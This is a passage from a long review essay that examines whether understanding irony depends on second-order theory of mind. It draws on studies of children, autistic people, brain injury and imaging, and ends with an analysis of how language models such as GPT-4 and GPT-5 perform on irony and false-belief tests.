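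The evidence against deception is even stronger in the 157 answers where the child took her remark for praise. Only 18 of these (11%) said that she was concealing something. In 89 (57%), the child invented new information, changed the facts or relied on the literal words, and the other 50 (32%) gave no relevant explanation. One six-year-old said that Xiaohong had wanted to knock the house down anyway and was pleased that Xiaoming had done it for her. Another child said that Xiaoming had made the house more beautiful.

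These children removed the clash by adjusting the story to fit the words. A six-year-old called Li noticed the clash but did not explain it. Li said that Xiaohong ought to be unhappy and asked why she still told Xiaoming that he had done a great job. This counts against the view that noticing a clash is enough to understand irony. Hancock, Dunham and Purdy likewise found that, in five- and six-year-olds, detecting a nonliteral remark and interpreting the speaker's intent are separable parts of understanding irony.

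Some children made the mistake that the second-order account predicts. A seven-year-old said that Xiaohong was unhappy but pretended to praise Xiaoming, because otherwise he wouldn't play with her any more. The child knew that Xiaohong didn't believe her own words, but missed that she expected Xiaoming to know this too. Even among the children who recognised Xiaohong's dissatisfaction but thought she was praising Xiaoming, only 11 of 43 gave such answers.

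Children in the lie-or-joke task nearly always say "lie", partly because they have to choose between "lying" and "just kidding", so a child who thinks the speaker is sincere has no way to say so. The remarks also differ. Frank almost certainly knows whether he cleaned up his own dishes, whereas Xiaohong is giving an opinion, and a child can imagine that she liked what happened. Older studies also conflict in this way. Zhao and colleagues describe one in which about 72% of children's responses to sarcastic remarks were classed as deceptive interpretations, and another in which only 22% of the responses that missed the sarcasm were classed that way. The two studies used different questions and calculated their percentages from different sets of responses, so neither figure is a general rate at which children mistake irony for lies.

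Zhao and colleagues' results are limited because both ironic stories use the same collapsing house, the children always heard the literal and deceptive stories first, and the researchers didn't have two people sort the mistakes independently. But the explanations make it unlikely that second-order belief is the only obstacle, or the first one most children meet.

### Does second-order understanding predict success?

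If children struggle with irony because they lack second-order understanding, those who are better at it should also be better at irony. *Sincere, Deceitful, and Ironic Communicative Acts* (Bosco and Gabbatore, 2017) tested both in 120 Italian children. The children watched short videos of two people talking or gesturing. In half the tasks they explained what someone had communicated, and in the other half they supplied a suitable sincere, deceitful or ironic response. They also heard stories that tested their understanding of second-order beliefs. In one story, Bobby doesn't know that Maxi has found out where their mother took the chocolate, and the children had to say where Bobby would look for Maxi.

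The average scores for spoken communication and second-order beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Age | Sincere | Deceitful | Ironic | Second-order beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3½–4 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5–5½ | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 6½–7 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 8–8½ | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Children mastered deceit well before irony, as expected from the second-order account. Bosco and Gabbatore explain the order differently. A deceitful remark conflicts only with what the speaker privately believes, while an ironic one also conflicts with what speaker and listener both know, so the listener has more to infer.

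Their main result supports this explanation. Age alone accounted for 26% of the variation in irony scores. Adding first-order theory of mind raised this by half a percentage point, and second-order theory of mind added almost nothing. First-order theory of mind did help predict how well children handled deceit.

Correcting for age matters because irony scores rise with almost anything that grows during childhood, whether or not it helps children understand irony. But the correction can also hide a real effect. If children get better at irony because their grasp of second-order beliefs improves as they get older, the correction will attribute some of that improvement to age, especially when the test of those beliefs is imprecise. Bosco and Gabbatore used only two second-order stories. Their irony score in this analysis also combined understanding with production, and speech with gestures.

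Oshchepkova, Kartushina and Kovyazina (2025), in *Understanding of ironic and literal utterances in 4–9-year-old typically developing children*, gave Köder and Falkum's stories to 267 Russian children. Once they allowed for age and other skills, auditory working memory predicted success with irony but theory of mind did not. Each extra point on a 34-point sentence-repetition test multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.2, perhaps because a child needs to hold the mother's instruction, the boy's behaviour and her remark in mind together. But repeating sentences also draws on language skills, and there were only three ironic stories. The evidence that anything beyond age and sex mattered was also borderline (p = 0.054).

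Neither result refutes the claim that second-order understanding is *necessary*. If it is necessary but not sufficient, many children will have it and still fail at irony, so the correlation could be weak and a regression is a poor test of the claim. A child who reliably understands irony without passing second-order tests would be much better evidence against it, and Zhao and colleagues mention a study in which some autistic children did this.

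The demands of the story probably matter too. Emil and his mother both know that his room is a mess, and Xiaoming saw the house fall, so a child who assumes that everybody knows what he knows will make no mistake about either of them. He will go wrong only when the speaker and listener know different things, as in the lie version of Frank's story. Zhao and colleagues discuss an earlier study with a consistent result, in which second-order understanding was associated with performance particularly when irony was unintended or failed to get across. The order in which children acquire these skills therefore supports the claim that they need second-order beliefs, or something equivalent, when they can't take shared knowledge for granted, rather than the broader claim that all irony requires such beliefs.

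### Teaching children irony

Training studies can show more than correlations because researchers change one thing and see whether children's understanding of irony improves. In an experiment by Szücs and Babarczy (2017), 20 children aged four to seven had three individual training sessions. The trainer asked what had really happened in a story, what the speaker knew about it and why a lie would make no sense, and then introduced irony as an alternative. The trained children's accuracy rose from 18% to 71%, while that of 19 untrained children rose from 15% to 18%. Neither language ability nor theory of mind correlated with how well the children understood irony.

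The improvement is large, but the test stories apparently all contained irony, so children could also have improved by learning to always choose the ironic answer. Lee, Sidhu and Pexman (2021) gave five- and six-year-olds a shorter lesson of about 15 minutes. Among children who started with low scores, those who had the lesson later detected irony with 68% accuracy, compared with 51% for those who heard a storybook without irony.

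*Learning Irony in School* (2025) reports on a 45-minute lesson for whole classes of ten-year-olds in Finland. A researcher taught them what irony is, how it contrasts with the situation, why people find it funny and how it may echo an earlier remark. Other classes had a lesson about reading. Only 49% of the children in the irony lesson said they had heard of irony before. Afterwards they understood ironic remarks better than the other children. The two groups still did equally well on literal remarks, so the children taught about irony hadn't simply started to see it everywhere. Their eye movements showed no sign that they had changed how they worked out the meaning of the remarks.

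A single lesson probably taught the ten-year-olds that people talk this way and prompted them to use abilities they already had, rather than giving them a new ability to think about other minds. That supports the view that missing knowledge causes some failures. *Wonderful! We've just missed the bus* also supports it, finding that eight-year-olds understood irony better if their mothers used more of it with them. However, the Finnish test compared ironic remarks only with literal ones. A child who had just learned to look for a contrast between words and situation would do well on it, but might still call Frank's lie a joke.

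## Irony in autism, brain injury and brain imaging

As children grow, their grasp of other people's beliefs improves along with their vocabulary, memory and experience, so it is hard to tell which of these they need to understand irony. Developmental conditions and brain injuries can impair some of these abilities and spare others. If understanding irony requires theory of mind, people who have trouble inferring what others think should miss irony even when their language is good, and people without such trouble should usually understand it.

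Researchers have tested this mostly with autistic people. Autism is a lifelong condition that clinicians diagnose from differences in social interaction and communication, together with restricted interests or repetitive behaviour. In the 1980s psychologists proposed that autistic people have a specific difficulty in attributing mental states to others. In a 2014 lecture, *Autism as a neurodevelopmental disorder of mind-reading*, Happé still described the social and communication difficulties as direct signs of this difficulty with mental states.

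### Simile, metaphor and irony

Francesca Happé's *Communicative competence and theory of mind in autism* (1993) took its predictions from relevance theory, Sperber and Wilson's general account of communication. Suppose the soprano is talking about the conductor:

| Remark | What the listener has to work out | Theory of mind needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simile: "He was like a bear" | What the words mean | None |
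| Metaphor: "He was a bear" | What she thinks, which her words express only loosely | First-order |
| Irony: "He was charming tonight" | What she thinks of the thought that he was charming | Second-order |

Happé divided 18 autistic people aged nine to 28 into three groups, averaging only six people each, based on their results in first-order and second-order false-belief tests. In one task, described in *Reasoning on Figurative Language*, they chose from several options to complete sentences with synonyms, similes or metaphors. Success with metaphors was associated with success on first-order tests. Only the participants who also passed second-order tests understood irony. Mazzarella and Noveck (2021) say in *Pragmatics and mind reading* that the results mostly, but not completely, fitted the three levels.

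However, people who pass second-order tests may also know more words. Norbury later gave 94 children aged eight to 15 an adapted version of the task and tested their knowledge of word meanings. Once she took that knowledge into account, false-belief scores no longer predicted how well the children understood metaphors.

Language may also explain some of the trouble with irony. A 2018 meta-analysis by Kalandadze and colleagues, which combined the results of many studies on autism and figurative language, found that autistic people scored on average 0.57 standard deviations lower than others, a moderate difference. But the difference was marginal or not significant when the two groups had similar language skills, as Panzeri, Mazzaggio and colleagues (2022) point out in *The atypical pattern of irony comprehension in autistic children*. The difference was also larger for metaphor than for irony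 and sarcasm, the reverse of what Happé's levels suggest. One possible reason is that many irony tests are easier than real irony.

### Choosing between two readings

In 2011 Coralie Chevallier and colleagues, including Happé, tested whether autistic adults could recognise irony from a speaker's voice. In one item, Glenn has decided to come by plane instead of train, and Ben tells him, "How clever of you!" Participants had to decide whether Ben thinks Glenn was right, because the trains are always late, or silly, because the plane takes longer. When Ben used a markedly ironic tone, autistic adults chose the ironic explanation as reliably as other adults did. Chevallier and colleagues concluded that autistic people have more trouble combining many social cues in a live conversation than taking another person's perspective.

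Other experiments gave similar results. In a study by Penny Pexman and colleagues, one puppet kicked a ball wide of the net and another said, "That was a great play." Participants chose a toy duck if they thought the speaker was being nice, or a toy shark if they thought the speaker was being nasty. The 18 autistic children and adolescents did as well as the non-autistic participants but found the ironic remarks less funny. Natalie Colich and colleagues also found no difference between autistic and non-autistic children and adolescents, in a test where every ironic remark clashed with the situation and came with a marked tone of voice and a telling facial expression.

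A participant could pass these tests without considering what the speaker believed. Someone who has learned that a certain drawl goes with the less obvious answer could simply apply that rule. Colich's participants had three cues that always indicated the same answer, so they needed to notice only one. As Kissine argued, rejecting the literal reading is enough when there is only one other answer.

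Autistic people may also learn such cues less readily than the good scores suggest. In *Attenuated impression of irony created by the mismatch of verbal and nonverbal cues*, participants judged remarks whose words expressed one emotion while the voice and face expressed another. Autistic participants were less likely than others to call these mismatches ironic.

### Understanding a request but missing a joke

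Deliens, Papastamou and colleagues (2018), in *Selective Pragmatic Impairment in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, investigated whether autistic people take all language too literally or have a particular problem with irony. They designed a harder irony test and compared it with a test of indirect requests. They tested 24 autistic people aged 15 to 52 and 24 non-autistic people of the same ages and sexes, with similar average IQs.

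For the requests, participants saw a grid of coloured shapes and two buttons marked "yes" and "no". A voice asked, for example, whether it was possible to move the red circle to the left of the yellow rectangle. Participants who clicked "yes" had taken this as a question, and those who moved the circle had taken it as a request. Autistic participants moved the shape at least as often as the others. They did so even with "Is it possible to...?", which French speakers mostly use for real questions, so they could not have relied on a stock phrase.

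The irony test used short videos. In one, a woman or man reminds George that he likes football and really doesn't like basketball, then asks if he would like to play basketball. George answers, "Yes, you know how much I like basketball!" Participants had to click on the ball he really wanted. Some videos left out the reminder, and George's tone and expression were neutral in some and ironic in others, so no single cue was always present.

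Autistic participants understood the sincere replies as well as non-autistic participants did, but they understood only about half of the ironic ones. Their odds of understanding an ironic reply (right answers divided by wrong ones) were a little under half those of the non-autistic participants. This implies that non-autistic participants were right only about two thirds of the time, so the test was hard for them too. The reminder multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.5 for autistic participants and 2 for non-autistic participants. George's tone and expression did not help either group.

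Deliens and colleagues conclude that autistic people can use context from their own point of view, which is enough for requests, but struggle when they have to adopt the speaker's. The contrast between the two tests is good evidence that autistic listeners are not simply literal-minded. Lack of interest is also an unlikely explanation, since the same people did well with requests and sincere replies.

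The evidence that second-order beliefs caused the difference is weaker. Deliens and colleagues measured IQ, empathy, planning and mental flexibility, but gave no false-belief test. George's reply also required less mind-reading than it seems to, because eight of the 12 ironic videos included the reminder. In those, a participant could have ignored his reply and clicked on the ball he was said to like. Autistic participants did worse than the others even in these videos. They may have trusted George's words over what they had just heard about him, like the Chinese children who decided that Xiaohong must have wanted her house knocked down. Gilbert MacKay and Adrienne Shaw also found that autistic children sometimes reinterpreted a situation to make an ironic remark literally true.

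### All or nothing

Group averages can hide large differences between individuals. Panzeri and colleagues tested 26 autistic children aged three to ten and two groups of non-autistic children, one matched for age and the other for grammar. The children heard six stories that ended in irony and four that ended in a sincere remark. Three of the ironic remarks were criticisms and three were compliments. One compliment was "You are a real bungler!", said to a girl who had wrongly feared that she would bungle things. The speakers used a suitable ironic or sincere tone.

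| Group | Average age | Correct on sincere stories | Correct on ironic stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 7.3 | 99% | 31% |
| Non-autistic, same age | 7.3 | 97% | 79% |
| Non-autistic, same grammar scores | 6.1 | 91% | 58% |

Grammar cannot explain this difference, because the autistic children did much worse than younger children whose grammar was no better. The autistic group averaged 31%, but hardly any child in it scored near that. The test had 12 questions about what the ironic speakers meant and whether they were praising or criticising. Of the 26 autistic children, 12 got every question wrong, six got every question right, six got one or two right, and two scored somewhere near half. No non-autistic child got every question wrong, and their scores were spread more evenly.

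The six successful children did better on theory-of-mind tests than the 18 who mostly failed, averaging 1.33 out of 3 on second-order questions compared with 0.28. Yet two of the six failed both the first-order and the second-order test. These two could refute the claim that understanding irony requires second-order beliefs, since they understood every ironic remark without showing that they could work out even a first-order false belief.

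Panzeri and colleagues suggest that the six children may have used a rule, such as "if someone says something blatantly false, they are being ironic and mean the opposite." Such a rule would explain why they found ironic compliments as easy as ironic criticisms, while other children found the compliments harder. Happé had earlier described autistic people working through theory-of-mind problems as if doing "mental arithmetic". If the suggestion is right, the clash view describes these six children well.

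Panzeri and colleagues call the idea speculative because they did not measure how the children reached their answers. A child can also fail a theory-of-mind test for reasons other than lacking theory of mind. The first-order test here was a single question about a plaster box with playing cards in it, which a tired or distracted child could easily get wrong. The counterexample consists of only two children, but both would have to be misclassified for it to disappear.

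Other studies have found a closer connection between irony and theory of mind. Song and colleagues (2024) found that 20 autistic children understood irony less well than 25 non-autistic children. Second-order theory of mind predicted irony scores, while executive function (skills such as planning and resisting impulses) was not significantly related to them. Saban-Bezalel and colleagues (2019) matched 20 autistic children with non-autistic children on second-order theory of mind, vocabulary and executive function. The autistic children still understood fewer ironic comic strips (79% against 89%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for scores on a test of interpreting hints.

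That last result can support either side. Hints and irony may both depend on recognising intentions, which a false-belief test measures poorly. But interpreting a hint is also quite similar to interpreting an ironic remark, and two similar language tests would probably give similar results whatever skill they depended on.

### Is the listener always at fault?

All these experiments treat the autistic listener as the one who has misunderstood. The sociologist Damian Milton disputes this. He argues that autistic and non-autistic people fail to understand each other because their experience and expectations differ, which he calls the "double empathy problem". *Theory of autistic mind* applies his argument to relevance theory. It cites experiments in which non-autistic people had trouble working out what autistic people felt or thought, and others in which autistic people understood one another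 well.

The article also questions the tests behind the usual account. It quotes Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau, who reviewed more than 50 theory-of-mind studies and concluded that the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind "fails empirically". Candida Peterson and Henry Wellman followed autistic, deaf and typically developing children for a year and a half, and most of the autistic children made steady progress. The autistic children understood that people can hide their feelings before they understood false beliefs, whereas typically developing children usually learn these in the opposite order. A false-belief test may therefore underestimate what an autistic child knows about other minds.

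The sixth and hardest step of Peterson and Wellman's scale is understanding sarcasm, so researchers who correlated irony scores with the whole scale would partly be comparing irony with itself.

If Milton is right, an autistic person may miss a non-autistic person's irony more because the two don't share expectations than because the autistic person lacks a general skill. This resembles the view that people miss irony because they lack background knowledge. In Sperber and Wilson's account, an ironic speaker echoes a hope or norm, and a listener who has never seen the point of that norm will have trouble recognising the echo.

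Defenders of the usual account can reply that autistic participants don't misunderstand everything that non-autistic speakers say. In Deliens and colleagues' study, they understood requests and sincere replies as well as others did, and Panzeri and colleagues' autistic children interpreted nearly all the sincere stories correctly. A general mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people should have affected their understanding of these too. Milton's supporters might answer that irony leaves more unsaid, so understanding it suffers most when people have less in common. Testing autistic listeners with irony from autistic speakers would help settle this, since their disadvantage should shrink or disappear if Milton is right.

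Mazzarella and Noveck offer a different defence of a role for mind-reading. They suggest that people may understand speech with a specialised form of mind-reading, separate from the one used in false-belief tests to predict where somebody will look for a hidden toy. An autistic person could then fail those tests and still understand many remarks, and the two children who failed both theory-of-mind tests would no longer be a puzzle. But false-belief tests would then be weak evidence about whether irony needs mind-reading, even when their results seem to show that it does.

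### Brain injury and other conditions

Unlike autism, which affects people from early childhood, a stroke can damage abilities that an adult has used for decades. In 1998 Ellen Winner and colleagues gave a version of the lie-or-joke task to adults with right-hemisphere brain damage. The adults' ability to tell lies from jokes correlated strongly with their understanding of second-order beliefs.

Unlike children, who usually call everything a lie, these adults were as likely to call a lie a joke as the reverse. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that people who once knew the difference mix the two up instead of falling back on a young child's default answer. Poor attention or memory would also produce mistakes in both directions. People with right-hemisphere damage often have trouble following conversations and stories, so losing track of who saw what could lower their scores on both beliefs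 and jokes.

People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are often talkative, expressive and very interested in other people, despite intellectual disability, so the condition can seem like the opposite of autism. Sullivan and colleagues gave the lie-or-joke task to 16 young people with Williams syndrome, 11 with Prader–Willi syndrome (another genetic condition) and 12 with an intellectual disability of unknown cause. The groups' average IQs were between 66 and 75.

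None of the 16 young people with Williams syndrome classified all four stories correctly, and only two people in each of the other groups did. In almost all the mistakes, participants called a joke a lie. When asked how they could tell, those with Williams syndrome mostly pointed out that the remark was false. Only one of their 32 explanations of the joke stories mentioned what both characters knew. Warmth and fluent speech are evidently not enough for this task. The other groups also did poorly, so general intellectual disability may account for much of the failure.

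Seven of the 16 participants passed the second-order questions and still failed to tell lies from jokes. The low pass mark weakens this as evidence that second-order understanding is not sufficient. A participant needed at least three right answers out of four yes-or-no questions, and someone who guesses has a 5 in 16 chance of that. If all 16 had guessed, about five would have been expected to pass.

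Annette Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues found that half of their participants with Williams syndrome understood sarcasm. Tone of voice may explain this better result. Sullivan and colleagues had the experimenter speak neutrally, while Karmiloff-Smith's participants may have heard a natural sarcastic tone. Sullivan and colleagues think that people with Williams syndrome are better at reading a feeling from a voice or face than at reasoning about beliefs. If so, they might recognise sarcasm without reasoning about second-order beliefs.

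The neuropsychologist Skye McDonald and colleagues developed The Awareness of Social Inference Test (TASIT), which uses videos of actors performing everyday conversations, so viewers can hear voices and see faces. The actors perform some scripts both sincerely and sarcastically, and other scenes contrast sarcasm with lies. Viewers answer questions about what the speakers think, feel and are trying to say. People with severe traumatic brain injury typically understand the sincere scenes about as well as uninjured people do, but have more trouble with sarcasm. Many also think more slowly, remember less and have difficulty recognising emotions, any of which could make a quick sarcastic exchange hard to follow.

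People with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that changes personality and social conduct, also tend to have more trouble with sarcastic scenes than with sincere ones. They often fail to recognise negative emotions such as anger and disgust. A viewer who can't see contempt in an actor's face lacks a useful cue to sarcasm, even if he could still work out what the actor believes.

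Some researchers studying schizophrenia have assumed, rather than tested, that understanding irony requires theory of mind. *Metaphor Comprehension in Schizophrenic Patients* describes two studies that used trouble with irony and metaphor as indirect evidence of a theory-of-mind impairment. Because this use of the results assumes the connection, they can't also be evidence for it. Schizophrenia also often affects attention, memory and reasoning, and any of these problems could make irony harder to understand.

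### What a brain scan can show

Brain imaging seems to offer a more direct test, because researchers can see which brain areas are active while a person understands irony. Nicola Spotorno and colleagues did this in 2012 with the singers' story and similar ones, using a scanner that tracked brain activity through changes in blood flow.

Ironic sentences produced more activity in a network of brain areas that also respond when people think about other minds, including the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the temporoparietal junctions, above and behind the ears. Activity in this network was also more closely connected with activity in language areas for ironic sentences. Spotorno and colleagues concluded that understanding an utterance involves mind-reading, and noted that their results contrasted sharply with those of seven earlier imaging studies of irony.

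The conclusion relies on what neuroscientists call reverse inference, which means reasoning backwards from an active area to the mental process that made it active. How far this is justified depends on how often the area is active for other reasons. If *M* stands for mind-reading and *A* for activity in the area, then by Bayes' theorem:

P(*M* | *A*) = P(*A* | *M*) × P(*M*) / [P(*A* | *M*) × P(*M*) + P(*A* | not *M*) × P(not *M*)]

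Suppose a brain area is active in 80% of tasks that involve mind-reading and 40% of tasks that don't, and someone thinks there is a 50% chance that irony involves mind-reading. Seeing the area active during an irony task should raise this to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. If the area were active in only 5% of other tasks, the chance would rise to 94%.

The temporoparietal junction, for example, also responds when something unexpected draws a person's attention. "Superb" is more surprising after a bad performance than after a good one, so noticing the clash between the word and the performance might produce some of the same activity. Activity across a whole network is better evidence than activity in one area, but it still doesn't show that mind-reading was necessary. A reader could recognise the irony from the clash and only then wonder what the soprano thought of the tenor. These two steps would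 be hard to separate in a scan because blood flow takes several seconds to respond.

Colich's autistic participants identified irony as well as non-autistic participants did, but their brain activity was more widespread and extended further into the medial prefrontal cortex. Interpreted in the same way as Spotorno's result, this would mean that they did more mind-reading. Researchers have more often suggested that they made extra effort or used a compensating strategy. Diane Williams and colleagues, whose autistic participants also did as well as others, found weaker coordination among language areas and no comparable increase in brain activity for irony. None of these scans can show whether a participant was considering the speaker's beliefs or applying a rule about false statements.

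The evidence favours the view that people ordinarily use some kind of mind-reading to understand irony. It is strongest for telling irony from lies. A clash between the remark and the facts doesn't help there, and the adults with right-hemisphere damage did worse if they had trouble with second-order beliefs. The evidence is weaker for obvious irony, which at least a few autistic children seem to understand without passing the usual tests of mind-reading. The six children with perfect scores heard no stories about lies. If they use a rule that blatant falsehoods are jokes, they should also call Frank's lie about the dishes a joke.

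## Do language models use the speaker's intent when they judge irony?

A language model that followed the rule "blatant falsehoods are jokes" would pass most irony tests but mistake blatant lies for jokes. In the best-known comparison of models with people on irony, the strongest model did better than the people, but the test included no lies.

### GPT-4 against people

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used 12 short stories, each ending in an ironic or sincere remark, and asked whether the speaker believed the remark. Fifty people took the test, and three models each took it 15 times in separate chats. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, scored significantly higher than the people. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, scored lower than the people because it took some ironic remarks as sincere, but it never took a sincere remark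 as ironic. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, also scored lower and made both kinds of mistake.

The stories were not publicly available, so GPT-4 probably hadn't memorised them. Its answers suggest that it could tell when a speaker disbelieved her own words. But "no, she doesn't believe it" is the right answer whether the speaker is being ironic or lying, and a model that only detected a clash between her words and the situation would usually give the same answer.

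Another test by Strachan and colleagues shows how a low score can mislead. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not realising that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 did much worse than people when asked whether the speaker in such stories knew the awkward fact. Its wrong answers nearly always said that the story didn't give enough information. GPT-4 was right every time when the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know.

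By contrast, LLaMA2-70B's score overstated its ability to infer what the speaker knew. The model beat people on the original question, where the correct answer was always that the speaker didn't know. In new stories, it answered "didn't know" about as often when the remark implied that the speaker knew as when the remark was neutral.

Van Dijk's *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (2025) reprints a 2023 study in which van Dijk, van Duijn and others compared 11 models with schoolchildren in the Netherlands. The study used seven Strange Stories, one of them about sarcasm. GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly on all seven, and did as well on new stories the researchers wrote on the same themes. It had more trouble with second-order false beliefs. When the scenario was new, it scored well below the seven- and eight-year-olds, who did poorly themselves, perhaps because they had to type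 explanations.

GPT-4 therefore somewhat resembled the two autistic children who understood every ironic remark but failed both theory-of-mind tests, though a single sarcastic story is very little evidence. Van Dijk suggests that models do well on the Strange Stories because books and internet forums are full of jokes, sarcasm and misunderstandings.

Babarczy and colleagues made the Strange Stories harder by removing repetitions, explicit mentions of what characters thought, and words that signalled cause and effect. In one of the stories, a captured soldier expects his enemies to disbelieve him, so he truthfully tells them where his army's tanks are. GPT-4o still did about as well as university students on the harder versions. The scores of Gemma 2, LLaMA 3.1 and Phi 3, which are much smaller models, fell significantly more than the students' did.

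GPT-4o evidently didn't need a story to state what the characters were thinking. Its scores are the best evidence in these comparisons that a model can work out intentions, but they also cover bluffs and other social situations, so they don't measure irony alone. Lombardi and Lenci (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models*, also object that the Strange Stories mix theory of mind with pragmatic skill, the ability to interpret language in context. A model could have strong pragmatic skill but little theory of mind.

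### The singers' story in fourteen versions

A better test of whether models use intent is to keep the remark and turn the irony into a lie. Guo, Sun and Guan (2026), in *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, did this with ten stories, including the one about the singers, here called Amy and Cathy. They wrote 14 versions of each:

| What changes | Versions | In the singers' story |
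|---|---|---|
| How well things went | 5 | The audience's response ranges from long applause to booing |
| Punctuation, layout or wording | 3 | For example, quotation marks around "superb" |
| Whether there is a remark to echo | 1 | Cathy predicts a superb performance |
| What the listener knows | 3 | Both singers know that it went badly, or Amy is talking to Bob, who wasn't there |
| Whether the speaker has a reason to lie | 2 | Amy is talking to a strict director who may dismiss her |

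The researchers translated the stories into Chinese and recruited 300 native speakers. Each person read 14 stories, one of each version, and answered five questions about each on a seven-point scale. Nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, gave probabilities for all 140 stories. The researchers tested one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of ten set-ups.

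| Question | People correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Does the speaker believe that things went well? | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Does she want the listener to think so? | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| Will the listener think so? | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| Does she expect the listener to think so? | 76.0% | 84.1% |

The models scored higher than people on every question about what somebody believed, wanted or expected, and lower only on irony. Guo and colleagues call this "intent-irony decoupling". In their view, models infer the speaker's intent but don't use it when they judge whether she is being ironic.

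### Sensitivity and bias

Accuracy doesn't show whether the models missed irony or saw too much of it. Guo and colleagues therefore used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". It uses the hit rate *H* (the share of ironic remarks judged ironic) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of other remarks judged ironic):

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

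*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is 0 for someone who can't tell irony from anything else and rises as they get better at it. Bias, *c*, is negative for someone who calls things ironic too readily and positive for someone who is too reluctant.

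The formulas also work backwards, since *z*(*H*) = *d′*/2 − *c* and *z*(*F*) = −*d′*/2 − *c*. People had a *d′* of 1.42 and a *c* of −0.41. This makes *z*(*H*) 0.71 + 0.41 = 1.12, or 87% hits, and *z*(*F*) −0.71 + 0.41 = −0.30, or 38% false alarms. (These rates imply an accuracy of 76%, slightly above the reported 74.6%. Perhaps the researchers treated ratings at the middle of the scale differently in the two calculations.)

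GPT-5 had a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.76 and a response bias (*c*) of −1.36, which correspond to a hit rate of about 99% and a false alarm rate of about 68%. The test had 80 ironic stories and 60 others, so GPT-5 missed about one ironic remark and called about 41 of the others ironic.

All ten set-ups had a higher *d′* than people and a much more negative *c*. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models are more sensitive to irony than people but have an "aggressive" bias towards seeing it. They suggest that training may have rewarded models for identifying irony.

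A program that only compared the remark with the facts would produce the same result. Guo and colleagues counted 60 stories as not ironic. Their totals for the five questions suggest that things went well or at least smoothly in 20 of these stories, the listener didn't know what had happened in another 20, and the speaker had a reason to lie in the remaining 20. The program would get the first 20 right and call the other 40 ironic.

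| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 38% | 1.42 | −0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 68% | 1.76 | −1.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 67% | 2.07 | −1.46 |
| Imaginary clash detector | 100% | 67% | 2.07 | −1.46 |

(The *z* of 100% is infinite, so the last two rows count 80 hits as 79.5, a common adjustment that reproduces the published figures for Gemini.)

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest *d′* of all the models, exactly the score the clash detector would get. That doesn't prove that Gemini was only comparing words with facts, because the totals don't show which 40 stories it got wrong. Models also saw some irony in stories where a performance had merely gone smoothly, rating them 0.38 on average. But a higher *d′* than people's is clearly no evidence of a better grasp of irony. When the hit rate is this high, a small change in the number of misses can also change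 *d′* a lot. Grok-4 had the same false-alarm rate as Gemini and apparently missed just one more ironic remark, yet its *d′* was only 1.81.

The comparison also casts doubt on bias as an explanation. If the models were merely biased toward answering "ironic", they would still rate lies as clearly less ironic than ironic remarks, and a stricter threshold would separate the two.

### When the remark is a lie

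In the version with the most explicit lie, Amy is talking to the strict director and doesn't want him to blame her. The models' average rating for whether she wants the listener to think well of the performance rose from 0.14 in the ordinary ironic version to 0.91 in this one. People's average rose from 0.25 to 0.75. The models' ratings evidently reflected her attempt to mislead the director.

In the statistical analysis, the lie lowered irony ratings by 2.21 for people but only about 0.83 for models. If these figures are log-odds, as is usual in such an analysis, the lie would lower a person's chance of calling the remark ironic from 80% to about 30%, and a model's from 94% to about 87%. Children who fail the lie-or-joke task usually make the opposite mistake and call the joke a lie.

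Guo and colleagues also report that people's irony ratings changed as expected when a story contained a remark to echo or when the listener didn't know the facts, while the models' ratings changed little. They take this as evidence that models don't judge irony in the way either the echoic or the pretence theory describes. The echo result is weak evidence because the models already rated the ordinary ironic stories at about 0.93 to 0.95, so an echo could hardly raise the ratings.

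The models could have lowered their ratings a lot when the listener didn't know the facts, so that result is more informative. But the speaker's intent is less clear in these stories than in the explicit lies. For example, Amy meets Bob in a bar after the show and tells him that it was superb. She may be lying, or she may be making a rueful joke that she is about to explain. A model that treats this as a joke will answer both that she doesn't want Bob to believe her and that she is being ironic. Those answers may be wrong about Amy, but they are consistent, so they don't show decoupling.

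Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to DeepSeek-V3.1. Its accuracy on irony was about 68% with or without reasoning, its false-alarm rate was 75% with reasoning and 73% without, and its accuracy on the speaker's intent was 81% with reasoning and 84% without. Guo and colleagues do not generalize from this one model. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, which can also reason before they answer, had the fewest false alarms but still called about two thirds of the non-ironic stories ironic.

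### Did the models misjudge Amy or the question?

Guo and colleagues conclude that models imitate irony comprehension without the mental processes behind it and lack the second-order theory of mind needed to connect lies with irony. The second claim is hard to reconcile with their own results, because the models answered second-order questions, such as what Amy expects the director to think, better than people did.

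The instructions may have caused some of the false alarms. They told the models that if a story showed "a discrepancy between the literal statement and the true attitude", the irony rating should be consistent with the ratings for belief and intent. A lie also involves such a discrepancy, so the sentence could easily have led a model to give lies a high irony rating.

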